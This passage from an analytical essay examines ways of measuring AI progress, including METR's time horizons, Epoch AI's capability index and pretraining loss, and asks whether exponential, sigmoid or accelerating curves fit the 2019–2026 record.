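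METR uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from a second to more than twenty hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so that one hour and four hours average to two. For tasks without reliable times, it relies mainly on experts' estimates. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a failure.

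The last step is a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the passes and failures. A later analysis by METR (2026) gives the formula, which can be rearranged as:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human. METR picks the h and β that make the model's actual results most likely. When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In the 2025 paper, horizons for 80% success were roughly five times shorter than those for 50%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed at about 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

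The averages don't show how much a model's success varies among tasks of similar length. METR originally measured the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster than people. Doing many short jobs doesn't lengthen a model's horizon, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

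The horizon of any one model is uncertain. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from under two hours to more than twenty. The choice of curve can also give a model a shorter horizon for strictly better results. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than fifteen minutes into passes, the model's horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, because the best-fitting curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

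The field matters even more. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to nine existing tests. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every expert had taken twice as long, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious because it changes the trend itself. The data may contain such an error, since most of METR's longer tasks have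 estimated times rather than measured ones.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, combines tests that no single model has taken in full. Old models score close to zero on the hardest tests and new ones score close to 100% on the easiest, so neither kind of test can compare them. Examiners face the same difficulty when pupils sit different papers, and item response theory is their standard solution. It estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. For AI models, the formula is:

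expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model should score 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, 73% when it is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

Suppose an old model took tests A and B, and a new one took B and C. Their results on B show how far apart the models are, and the new model's result on C then shows how much harder C is than B. Epoch AI does this for all the models and tests at once, looking for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the actual scores.

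The resulting numbers have no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but it could have set them at 0 and 1, so the 15% difference in score doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Whether equal gaps in score represent equal improvements is harder to determine, because the formula assumes that every test has an S-curve of the same basic shape. Under that assumption, going from 27% to 50% on a test always takes the same improvement as going from 50% to 73%. A different curve might fit the scores about as well and give different gaps between the models.

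### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss doesn't depend on human experts or exam questions. During pretraining, a model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, sets out the calculation:

loss = average of −log₂(p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A token adds one bit to the total before averaging if p was 1/2, and three bits if p was 1/8. The loss is also the average number of bits per token needed to store the text with the model's help, which is why OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats predicting text and compressing it as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of this loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

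Capability has no unit of its own, and loss is an imperfect substitute, even though it is measured in bits, which have a true zero. Loss has a floor because no model can predict a stranger's telephone number, just as a test score has a ceiling at 100%. Nobody knows how to convert bits into abilities, either. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, after OpenAI published its losses in November 2026, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss.

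The measure also misses everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), he also wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly raised scores on measures such as the ECI while hardly changing the loss. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable.

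Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a model's loss fails to capture. He compared nineteen reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on the ECI on average, about half the yearly improvement of the best open models overall. In his extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does appear in text.

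### One record, two pictures

The time horizon and the ECI are based on much the same formula. In METR's logarithmic form, the success rate depends on β(log h − log t), while in Epoch AI's formula the score depends on a(C − D). The logarithm of the horizon, log h, corresponds to capability, C, and the logarithm of the task's length, log t, corresponds to difficulty, D. If the two measures track the same ability, steady gains on the ECI should appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

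On a chart with a linear scale, the index rises in nearly a straight line, while the time horizon curves sharply upward. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, the index rose by 20 points and the horizon went from less than half an hour to more than two hours. Epoch AI lists best index scores of 144.6 at the end of March 2025, 150.0 in August, 155.1 in December and 158.6 in March 2026, a steady pace of about 15 points a year. Over much the same period, the longest time horizon grew from about two hours in April 2025 to about five in November and twelve in February 2026.

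Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of twelve hours, up from five for Opus 4.5. That seven-hour gain is larger than all earlier progress combined when measured in hours, but it is only about a tenth of the progress since GPT-2 when measured in doublings, because GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was roughly two seconds. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for acceleration in the logarithm of the time horizon, because progress on that scale is approximately linear. An analyst who used hours instead would find acceleration even if the doubling time had never changed.

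Neither picture is right for every purpose. Hours are the better unit for an employer who pays by the hour, if the jobs resemble METR's tasks. But people don't usually measure ability that way. A mathematician may need an hour for a problem that would take a beginner a thousand hours, and few would say that the mathematician is a thousand times as intelligent.

### Exponential computing, linear results

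The same ambiguity affects the best-known evidence on what faster computers have achieved. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso compared computing power with performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement, depending on the field. They found that multiplying computing power only added to performance, so exponential growth in computing gave roughly linear gains. Economists usually assume instead that multiplying an input multiplies the output by some factor.

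Doubters can read this as evidence of severe diminishing returns. If decades of exponential growth in computing produced only steady progress, an explosion in machine intelligence would need inputs that grow much faster than exponentially. Progress would also slow as soon as growth in computing did.

Believers can reply that the results look linear because of the units. A linear rise in Elo rating was enough to take chess computers past every human player. But a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one, so if a program gains 400 points a decade, its odds of beating a particular grandmaster grow exponentially: 1 to 10, then even, then 10 to 1, then 100 to 1.

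The reply works well for chess but less well for weather forecasting, where useful forecasts have reached roughly one day further ahead each decade. A day is a natural unit, and it would be strange to call an eight-day forecast exponentially better than a seven-day one. The doubters' practical warning also holds in any unit. To the extent that progress depends on computing power, the next improvement takes twice as long when computing power grows half as fast.

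### What survives a change of scale

A sound argument about acceleration should rest on comparisons that come out the same on every scale. The simplest is the order of the models, because rescaling the axis cannot put a weaker score above a stronger one. Switching to a different measure can change the order, however. In late November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best score on the ECI, while Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon.

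A smooth change of scale also preserves the date of a sharp break, but it can straighten a gradual bend. A scale can itself have a kink. METR's suite joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, progress will seem to speed up as models move from the short tasks to the longer ones.

The ratio of the slopes just before and just after a break survives as well. If y = f(x) converts an old score x into a new score y, then:

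slope of y = f′(x) × slope of x

At the break, x has the same value on both sides, so f′(x) cancels out of the ratio. Suppose a score rises by 10 points a year until it reaches 100, and by 20 points a year after that. The growth rate, which is the slope on a logarithmic scale, jumps from 10% to 20% at the break, so the slope doubles on both scales. But the growth rate is 12.5% two years before the break and 14.3% two years after, so someone who compared those two rates would report an acceleration of only 14%.

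If one measure is just a smooth rescaling of another, both should speed up on the same date and by the same ratio. Epoch AI found that the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024 and the time horizon by 40% in October 2024. These differences may come from noise, or from averaging the slopes over years on each side of the break, so the two could still be measuring much the same ability. Pretraining loss is a clearer case of a mismatch, because Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, put the break in OpenAI's losses in February 2026, almost two years after the break in the ECI.

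A forecaster can also measure progress by how many months or years ahead of the earlier trend a model is. Suppose the longest time horizon has been doubling every seven months, and a new model reaches twelve hours when the trend has reached six. The model is seven months ahead. Redrawing the model and the old trend on another scale doesn't change this, because the trend still reaches the model's level seven months later. The answer changes only if someone fits a new straight line to the old data on the new scale. The lag between two companies is an even safer measure because it needs no extrapolation. If one company reaches a given score in March and another reaches it in September, the second is six months behind on any scale.

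### An infinite horizon without infinite ability

The time horizon can go to infinity while ability grows at an ordinary pace. Suppose that for each hour a task would take a human, a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake that it fails to repair, and that one such mistake ruins the task. The model has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-hour task, so its horizon is 69 hours. If the hourly risk then falls by 0.2 percentage points a year, the horizon grows to 86 hours after one year, then to 115, 173 and 346. After five years the risk reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite.

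A straight-line fall in the error rate produces a hyperbola in the horizon, with a singularity on the date the error rate reaches zero. But this only means that the model has stopped making mistakes. It could finish a bookkeeping job of any length and still be unable to discover a new law of physics. Even an imperfect model could have an infinite 50% horizon. If it succeeded at 60% of tasks regardless of their length, its success rate would never fall to 50%.

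*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defined the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human experts. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months under METR's own definition over the same period. A follow-up discussion, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, gives the result for Claude Opus 4.5, which is about 844,000 years. That drops to 35.9 minutes if well-paid humans would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks. The horizon is so sensitive because it is the point where the model's and the humans' reliability curves cross. When the two curves fall at nearly the same rate, a small change in either can move that point enormously.

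Ever shorter doubling times for the time horizon are therefore not enough to establish an intelligence explosion. A forecaster who predicts one should name a second measure that would also have to speed up. The METR author thinks there is a good argument for an eventually infinite horizon and expects growth to become super-exponential at some point, but has little data on how sharply. In a well-known forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, changing the setting for how sharply growth speeds up can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

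## Can an exponential be told from a sigmoid before it bends?

Forecasters who agree on a unit can still disagree about the shape of the curve, because the lower part of a sigmoid is almost the same as an exponential. Even if they all measure AI by METR's time horizon and accept its figures, some will expect the doublings to continue and others will expect them to stop.

### How small the gap is

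Rearranging the formula for a logistic curve shows how close the two are:

logistic = E / (1 + E/K)

Here K is the ceiling and E is the exponential that the logistic follows at first. When E is a hundredth of K, the formula divides E by 1.01, so the logistic is about 1% below the exponential. When E reaches K, the formula divides E by 2. The logistic is then at its inflection point, half the ceiling, and is only one doubling behind the exponential.

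In the table, a quantity starts at 1, doubles every year at first and has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 3% |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 80% |

The percentage by which the logistic falls below the exponential always equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. To notice the ceiling when the logistic has reached a fifth of it, an observer has to detect a 20% gap between the curves.

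In practice the two are harder to tell apart, because a forecaster has to fit the exponential to the same data. The best straight line on a logarithmic chart through the logistic's values for years 0 to 8 has a doubling time of 12.4 months instead of 12 and stays within 8% of every value, so the forecaster would see steady exponential growth. By year 12 the line would predict about 3,200, four times the true figure.

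Real measurements have errors much larger than 8%. One of the original METR paper's main authors, writing for METR, estimates that the usual error in a time horizon is about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. A measured horizon of two hours could then mean a true horizon of one to four hours. For a single model, the gap between the exponential and the sigmoid becomes as large as that error only at the inflection point.

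Averaging nine models with independent errors of that size would reduce the error to a factor of about 1.26, which is small enough in principle to notice a sigmoid at a fifth of its ceiling. But the models METR tests all attempt the same tasks, so they share some of their errors, and a shared error that grows with task length can create a false bend or hide a real one.

The height of the ceiling is even harder to find. In the formula, K matters only through the ratio E/K, which is tiny at first. In year 6, the quantity in the table is 60 if the ceiling is 1,000 and 64 if it is 10,000. Someone who measures 64, accurate to 10%, can rule out ceilings below about 600 but can't tell 1,000 from a million.

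METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to time horizons, partly because small differences between data sets produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings, when all the data come from the left-hand side of the curve. METR also calls the logistic a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing. This second reason is weaker, because a logistic with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential and can always fit about as well as one. Many lower ceilings fit about as well too, so the fit doesn't determine the ceiling.

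### The sigmoid of June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that the bend has already happened. The paper fits a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for fifteen leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and finds an inflection point on 6 June 2025. METR had reported that its own logistic fits put the inflection point far in the future.

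Scott Alexander cites this curve as the worst example of a sigmoid announced too soon, but the paper is more careful than that suggests. Ge and colleagues say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. Their version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in it they repeat the same modest aim and call for stricter evaluation of AI forecasts.

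To show fragility, they need only a sigmoid that fits the record about as well as METR's exponential. By their own measure, the sigmoid fits far better, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for the exponential. The sigmoid typically misses by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

Those figures depend on measuring errors in minutes. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes by 10% adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting zero for GPT-4 instead of five minutes adds only about 25. The 2025 models therefore determine the curve's shape, and it can be badly wrong for all earlier models. A logistic curve that has its inflection point in June 2025 and passes near that year's models predicts a horizon of well under a minute for GPT-4. For GPT-2, which METR measured at about two seconds, it predicts less than a thousandth of a second.

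METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same at two seconds as at two hours. On that scale the exponential fits much better. METR's measurement errors grow with the horizon; if they stayed within a fixed number of minutes, fitting in minutes would be the better choice. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a plausible range of 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A curve that typically passes within five minutes of such uncertain points is partly fitting noise.

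Ge and colleagues also tested each curve on the same fifteen models they had used to fit it. Measuring error this way favors flexible curves, since a curve with fifteen adjustable numbers could pass through all fifteen points and still be useless for forecasting. They list this as a key limitation and warn that their comparison isn't fair because they fitted the curves in different ways.

One of their own results shows how much the fitting method matters. They tried a version of their larger model in which both parts grow exponentially. METR's plain exponential is this model with one part switched off, so the larger model should fit at least as well. But its error was 2,875, more than eight times the plain exponential's, probably because they fitted it to AI models' passes and failures on individual tasks and then judged it on minutes. We therefore can't use these errors to rank the curve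 shapes.

### Two sigmoids multiplied together

The larger model is the more interesting part of the paper, because it offers a reason for a slowdown. It divides a model's ability into base capability, which comes mainly from pretraining, and reasoning, which companies began to train deliberately with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Leaving out a constant for the units, the formula is:

horizon = base × (1 + c × reasoning)

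The base and reasoning terms each follow a sigmoid over time, and c sets how much reasoning adds. For models that don't reason, the bracket equals 1. The formula multiplies the two parts because, according to the paper, reasoning is useless without a strong base model and greatly increases what a strong one can do.

In their fit, base capability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning took over as the source of growth. They projected that reasoning would pass its own inflection point on 6 June 2026. That date is more than six months after the last model in the data, and it rests on at most seven reasoning models, all from before the supposed bend. The algebra shows that such an estimate can't be precise.

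They also prove a theorem about what happens when several sigmoids are multiplied. Suppose there are k of them, with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, all k grow exponentially and their growth rates add up. Each time one levels off, the product loses that share of its growth. With two technologies that each improve by 50% a year, the product at first grows by 125% a year, because 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. After the first levels off it grows by 50% a year, and after the second it stops. Between the first and last inflection points, the product is roughly:

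exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

Here x is time and α is the spacing between inflection points. On a logarithmic chart this is the rising half of an upside-down parabola, which gets flatter all the way to the top.

The theorem is sound, but the plateau follows from assuming that k is fixed. If somebody invents another technology that multiplies the rest, growth continues. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model has a plateau built in unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and they leave it to others to judge whether one is coming.

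The theorem also fits the record less well than the model does. In a product of plain sigmoids, the growth rate can only fall, but in METR's original data it rose. Horizons doubled every 196 days over the whole period, every 165 days from 2023 and every 109 days from 2024. The fitted model can reproduce this rise because the "1 +" in its formula leaves the horizons of older AI models unchanged and adds a burst of growth when reasoning arrives. The theorem has no such term, so it describes only what would happen after the burst.

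### What the next models did

Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling of their single sigmoid, but a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The leading models around June 2025 had horizons of about 100 minutes, so the ceiling must be near 200 minutes.

METR had already published an estimate above that ceiling. In December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, it added Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, but the model isn't among the paper's fifteen models. The estimate's range was too wide to refute the ceiling on its own.

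In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, which changed the horizons of older models, so the sigmoid's ceiling needs adjusting for a fair comparison with later models. GPT-5's horizon rose the most, by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Raising the ceiling by the same 55% favors the sigmoid and puts the ceiling at about 5.2 hours. The table compares this ceiling with a simple exponential that starts from GPT-5's new figure and doubles every 196 days, the long-run pace METR measured.

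| Model | Adjusted ceiling (hours) | Exponential (hours) | METR's estimate (hours) | 95% range (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 2.8–12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 12 | 5.3–66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 16 or more | 8.5–55 |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the range for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the range for Mythos Preview. The ceiling is just below the first range and far below the second, and without the generous adjustment it is far below both. Placing the inflection point in June 2025 was a mistake, and the models that showed this came out within weeks of the paper.

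The exponential did better than this sigmoid, but it was still too low both times in 2026, and for Mythos Preview it fell just below METR's range. So the results that refute this sigmoid also cast doubt on a steady doubling every 196 days. They are not evidence against a ceiling of 1,000 hours, whose effect would not have been visible yet.

The two-part model held up a little longer. Its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened, so Mythos Preview was well above both. In November 2026, when the predicted plateau should have been visible, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

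Time horizons are hard to measure, so the curve could appear to bend even if AI progress hadn't slowed. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it has timed people on only five of the tasks that take eight hours or more. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) had already suggested in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. If measured horizons now stopped rising, the cause might be a shortage of long tasks rather than a limit on AI.

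### Lindy's law

Forecasters can't determine the ceiling from early data, but they may use Lindy's law, which doesn't require knowing it. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander takes the law to mean that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026, and gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within another two years.

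He doesn't show the calculation, but it is short. Assume that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend that is t years old ends within another s years only if that share is more than t/(t + s), so:

chance of ending within s years = s / (t + s)

For a trend that has lasted seven years (t = 7), the chance that it ends within the next two (s = 2) is 2/9, or 22%. The chance reaches one half when s equals t, so the trend is as likely as not to last another seven years.

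Alexander describes the law in terms of an average, but the seven more years in this formula are a median. The formula's average is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long. The formula belongs to a family called Pareto distributions, and the member of that family with an average of seven more years gives a chance of 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%, that the trend ends within two years. That is nearly double the chance under the original formula.

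The start date matters even more. Each row of the next table gives a defensible date for when the present trend began.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic computing speeds up, about 1944 | 82 years | 2% |
| Neural networks begin to overtake other methods, 2012 | 14 years | 13% |
| Alexander's scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| First reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

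Alexander says the rule predicts when a trend will change shape, counting from its last change. On that reading, the last row may be the right one, since horizons have doubled faster since 2024. But a change of shape can also be a speed-up, so if the chance of a change is 50%, the chance of a slowdown is lower than that.

The assumption of a random moment is doubtful too, because people start arguing about the end of a trend when it has become impressive, which may be late in its life. If people only notice a trend in the second half of its life, the chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years doubles to 44%. If they only notice it in the first half, the chance is zero, because the trend has at least seven years left. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for AI.

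Knowledge of the mechanism behind a trend should override Lindy's law, as Alexander accepts. By 1960, world population growth had been accelerating for almost two thousand years. Lindy's law would have given the acceleration less than a 1% chance of ending within fifteen years, but it did. Birth control, which the woman in Nova Scotia raised in her letter to von Foerster, was better evidence than the age of the trend.

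Alexander points out that AI forecasters understand how data centres work and what they cost, but not how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data or why larger models keep improving so predictably. He argues that anyone who is sure AI will never reach some alarming level should either present a model of its growth or explain why they don't use Lindy's law. This demand is reasonable, and it applies to believers as well. Under Lindy's law, a trend that is seven years old in 2026 has only a 27% chance of lasting until 2045.

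### Testing curves on data they haven't seen

The best check on a fitted curve is to hide some of the data, fit the curve to the rest and see how well it predicts the hidden part. In the first table, the straight line fitted to years 0 to 8 is never off by more than 8% over those years, but it is 28% too high in year 9 and 67% too high in year 10.

The choice of which data to hold out matters. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used five-fold cross-validation on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They divided the data into five parts, fitted to four of them, predicted the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been predicted. They graded the predictions with scoring rules that reward honest probabilities, so a method can't gain by being overconfident.

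Nguyen and Fithian's method did better than METR's. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If a line of models improved at a steady pace, its horizon would grow quickly through that range and then more slowly, and an analyst could mistake the slowdown for the bend of a sigmoid.

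This kind of test improves the estimates of individual horizons, but it doesn't tell us which curve to extend. Nguyen and Fithian don't use release dates in their fits or challenge the exponential trend. If an analyst hides year 5 and keeps years 4 and 6, almost any smooth curve will predict year 5 well. To test a forecast, the analyst has to hide the latest models and predict their horizons from the earlier ones, or publish a prediction and wait for new models.

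*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) estimated that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of 16 hours, before METR had published a horizon for it. The estimate was based on how earlier models' horizons related to their combined scores on other tests. A month later METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is a good result for the method, although METR's range was wide enough that a forecast of 9 hours or 50 would also have fit.

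One successful forecast can't show which curve is right when the curves agree for the next few months. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's task results, including a steady exponential, one that speeds up and one that levels off, and all four fitted equally well. Horizons reach 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 on the steady exponential, and between July 2028 and March 2032 on the accelerating curve. A forecaster who used only the steady exponential would have reported an uncertainty of just over two years. Including the accelerating curve widens it to more than five, and horizons may never reach 125 years on a curve that levels off.

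Upward bends are as hard to establish as downward ones, and a badly chosen test can detect them where none exist. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes to detect super-exponential growth in AI by checking whether acceleration is itself increasing, which means a positive third derivative. But every plain exponential also has a positive third derivative, as does a logistic curve until it reaches about 21% of its ceiling. Someone who applied the definition alone could therefore find a "jolt" in a trend that was about to level off.

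Orban generated artificial records from known curves, added noise and counted how often his detector was right, and this part of his procedure is worth copying. At the highest noise level, the detector caught 85% of the true jolts and raised false alarms in 15% of the other cases. Anyone who claims to have found a bend in METR's data could likewise simulate fifteen models on a pure exponential, with errors as large as METR's, and count how often their method falsely detects an inflection point.

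The surest way to find a ceiling early is to use evidence other than the curve. Suppose the first table counts people who have caught an infection in an isolated town of 1,000. A doctor would know K before the first case, and could predict a slowdown around year 10 from two years of data. An engineer can sometimes estimate a machine's limit in the same way, from the strength of its materials. A forecaster who expects AI to level off needs a comparable figure, such as the most computing power that companies could afford or the power grid could support, and an estimate of how much ability it would produce.

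## Is AI progress speeding up in 2026?

As of late 2026, the main measures of AI progress conflict on whether it is speeding up. Epoch AI's capability index has risen about twice as fast since 2024 as it did before, but its pace hasn't changed again this year. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, however, began to fall about seven times faster in February. Neither change is evidence for an intelligence explosion unless the pace keeps rising.

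### A step, a new slope and a rising growth rate

Progress can get ahead of its old trend in three ways. In a step, it jumps once and then returns to its old pace. With a new slope, the pace changes once and stays at the new level. With a rising growth rate, the pace itself keeps increasing. Suppose that a capability index has been gaining 10 points a year and then gains 20 in year 2:

| Year | Step | New slope | Rising growth rate |
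|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 3 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| 4 | 150 | 170 | 200 |
| 5 | 160 | 190 | 250 |

The columns are identical at the end of year 2, so we can't tell from one surprising year which one we are in. If equal gains on the index correspond to equal numbers of doublings in the time horizon, a new slope means that the doubling time shortens once and then stays constant. Only the last column shows super-exponential growth, which Good's intelligence explosion requires.

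A step can also take years, and until it ends it looks like a new slope. For example, a company might raise reinforcement learning from almost nothing to a large share of its computing budget. Progress would be fast while the share was rising and would slow once it could rise no further. The gain would still be large. If time horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years and then went back to doubling every seven months, they would stay about eleven times as long as on the old trend, or two years ahead of schedule.

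### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* estimated that the longest time horizons were doubling about every seven months. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the figure at about 3.6 months. Horizons grow about 3.3-fold a year at the older pace and about tenfold at the newer one.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the doubling time halved between those two dates, because the answer depends on which models an analyst includes. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it published doubling times for three periods:

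| Models released from | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A single change of slope, without continuing acceleration, would make the doubling times shrink down the table, because later starting dates leave out more of the slow years. If horizons doubled every seven months until the start of 2024 and every three months after that, the average doubling time at the end of 2025 would be 5.1 months since 2019, 3.7 months since 2023 and three months since 2024.

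The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. The revision cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although METR was mostly testing the same models. It lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. METR thinks the trend changed slightly because the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The November doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is longer than the 89 days in the table, but that doesn't mean progress slowed during 2026, because METR had by then added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

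The most serious doubt about the trend is whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. ErnestScribbler found the doubling time robust but had no data to test this. If METR did, its recorded times for those tasks are too short for a typical expert, so the horizons of recent models should be longer and progress has been faster than METR reports. If experts overestimated how long the untimed tasks would take, METR would instead be overstating progress.

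Fast progress makes these errors harder to correct. If horizons grow tenfold a year, a model with a 16-hour horizon is followed a year later by one with a 160-hour horizon. A task of that length takes a person four working weeks, and METR would have to pay several specialists to attempt each one. It has struggled to do this even for day-long tasks.

### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration with a test designed for forecasting. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest. The others included a line with one break, separate lines for reasoning models and other models,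 and several curves that keep bending upwards.

Epoch AI tested the curves on data that hadn't been used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and checked how well the curve predicted later ones. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and made new predictions, repeating this to the end of the record. The main score was the typical error over the following six months. To check whether the top result depended on a single model, Epoch AI left out observations in turn and looked at whether another curve came first.

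It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because companies have changed how often they release models. A company that splits one large improvement into four small releases adds more points to the chart without making faster progress. The main conclusions were the same each time.

Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had clearly sped up compared with a straight line from 2023. The pair of lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, so the change in 2024 looks like both a jump and a faster rate of improvement. But on each measure, some of the curves that keep bending upwards also predicted well. So the study is good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence that it has stopped speeding up.

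The winning pair of lines also benefited from hindsight. Epoch AI hid later scores from each fit, but its analysts already knew about reasoning models when they chose the curves. A forecaster in June 2024, three months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, would have had no reason to draw a separate line for them. Predicting the next change of slope this way would require knowing in advance which invention will cause it.

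WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break in the trend could easily go undetected.

### Is only easily checked work speeding up?

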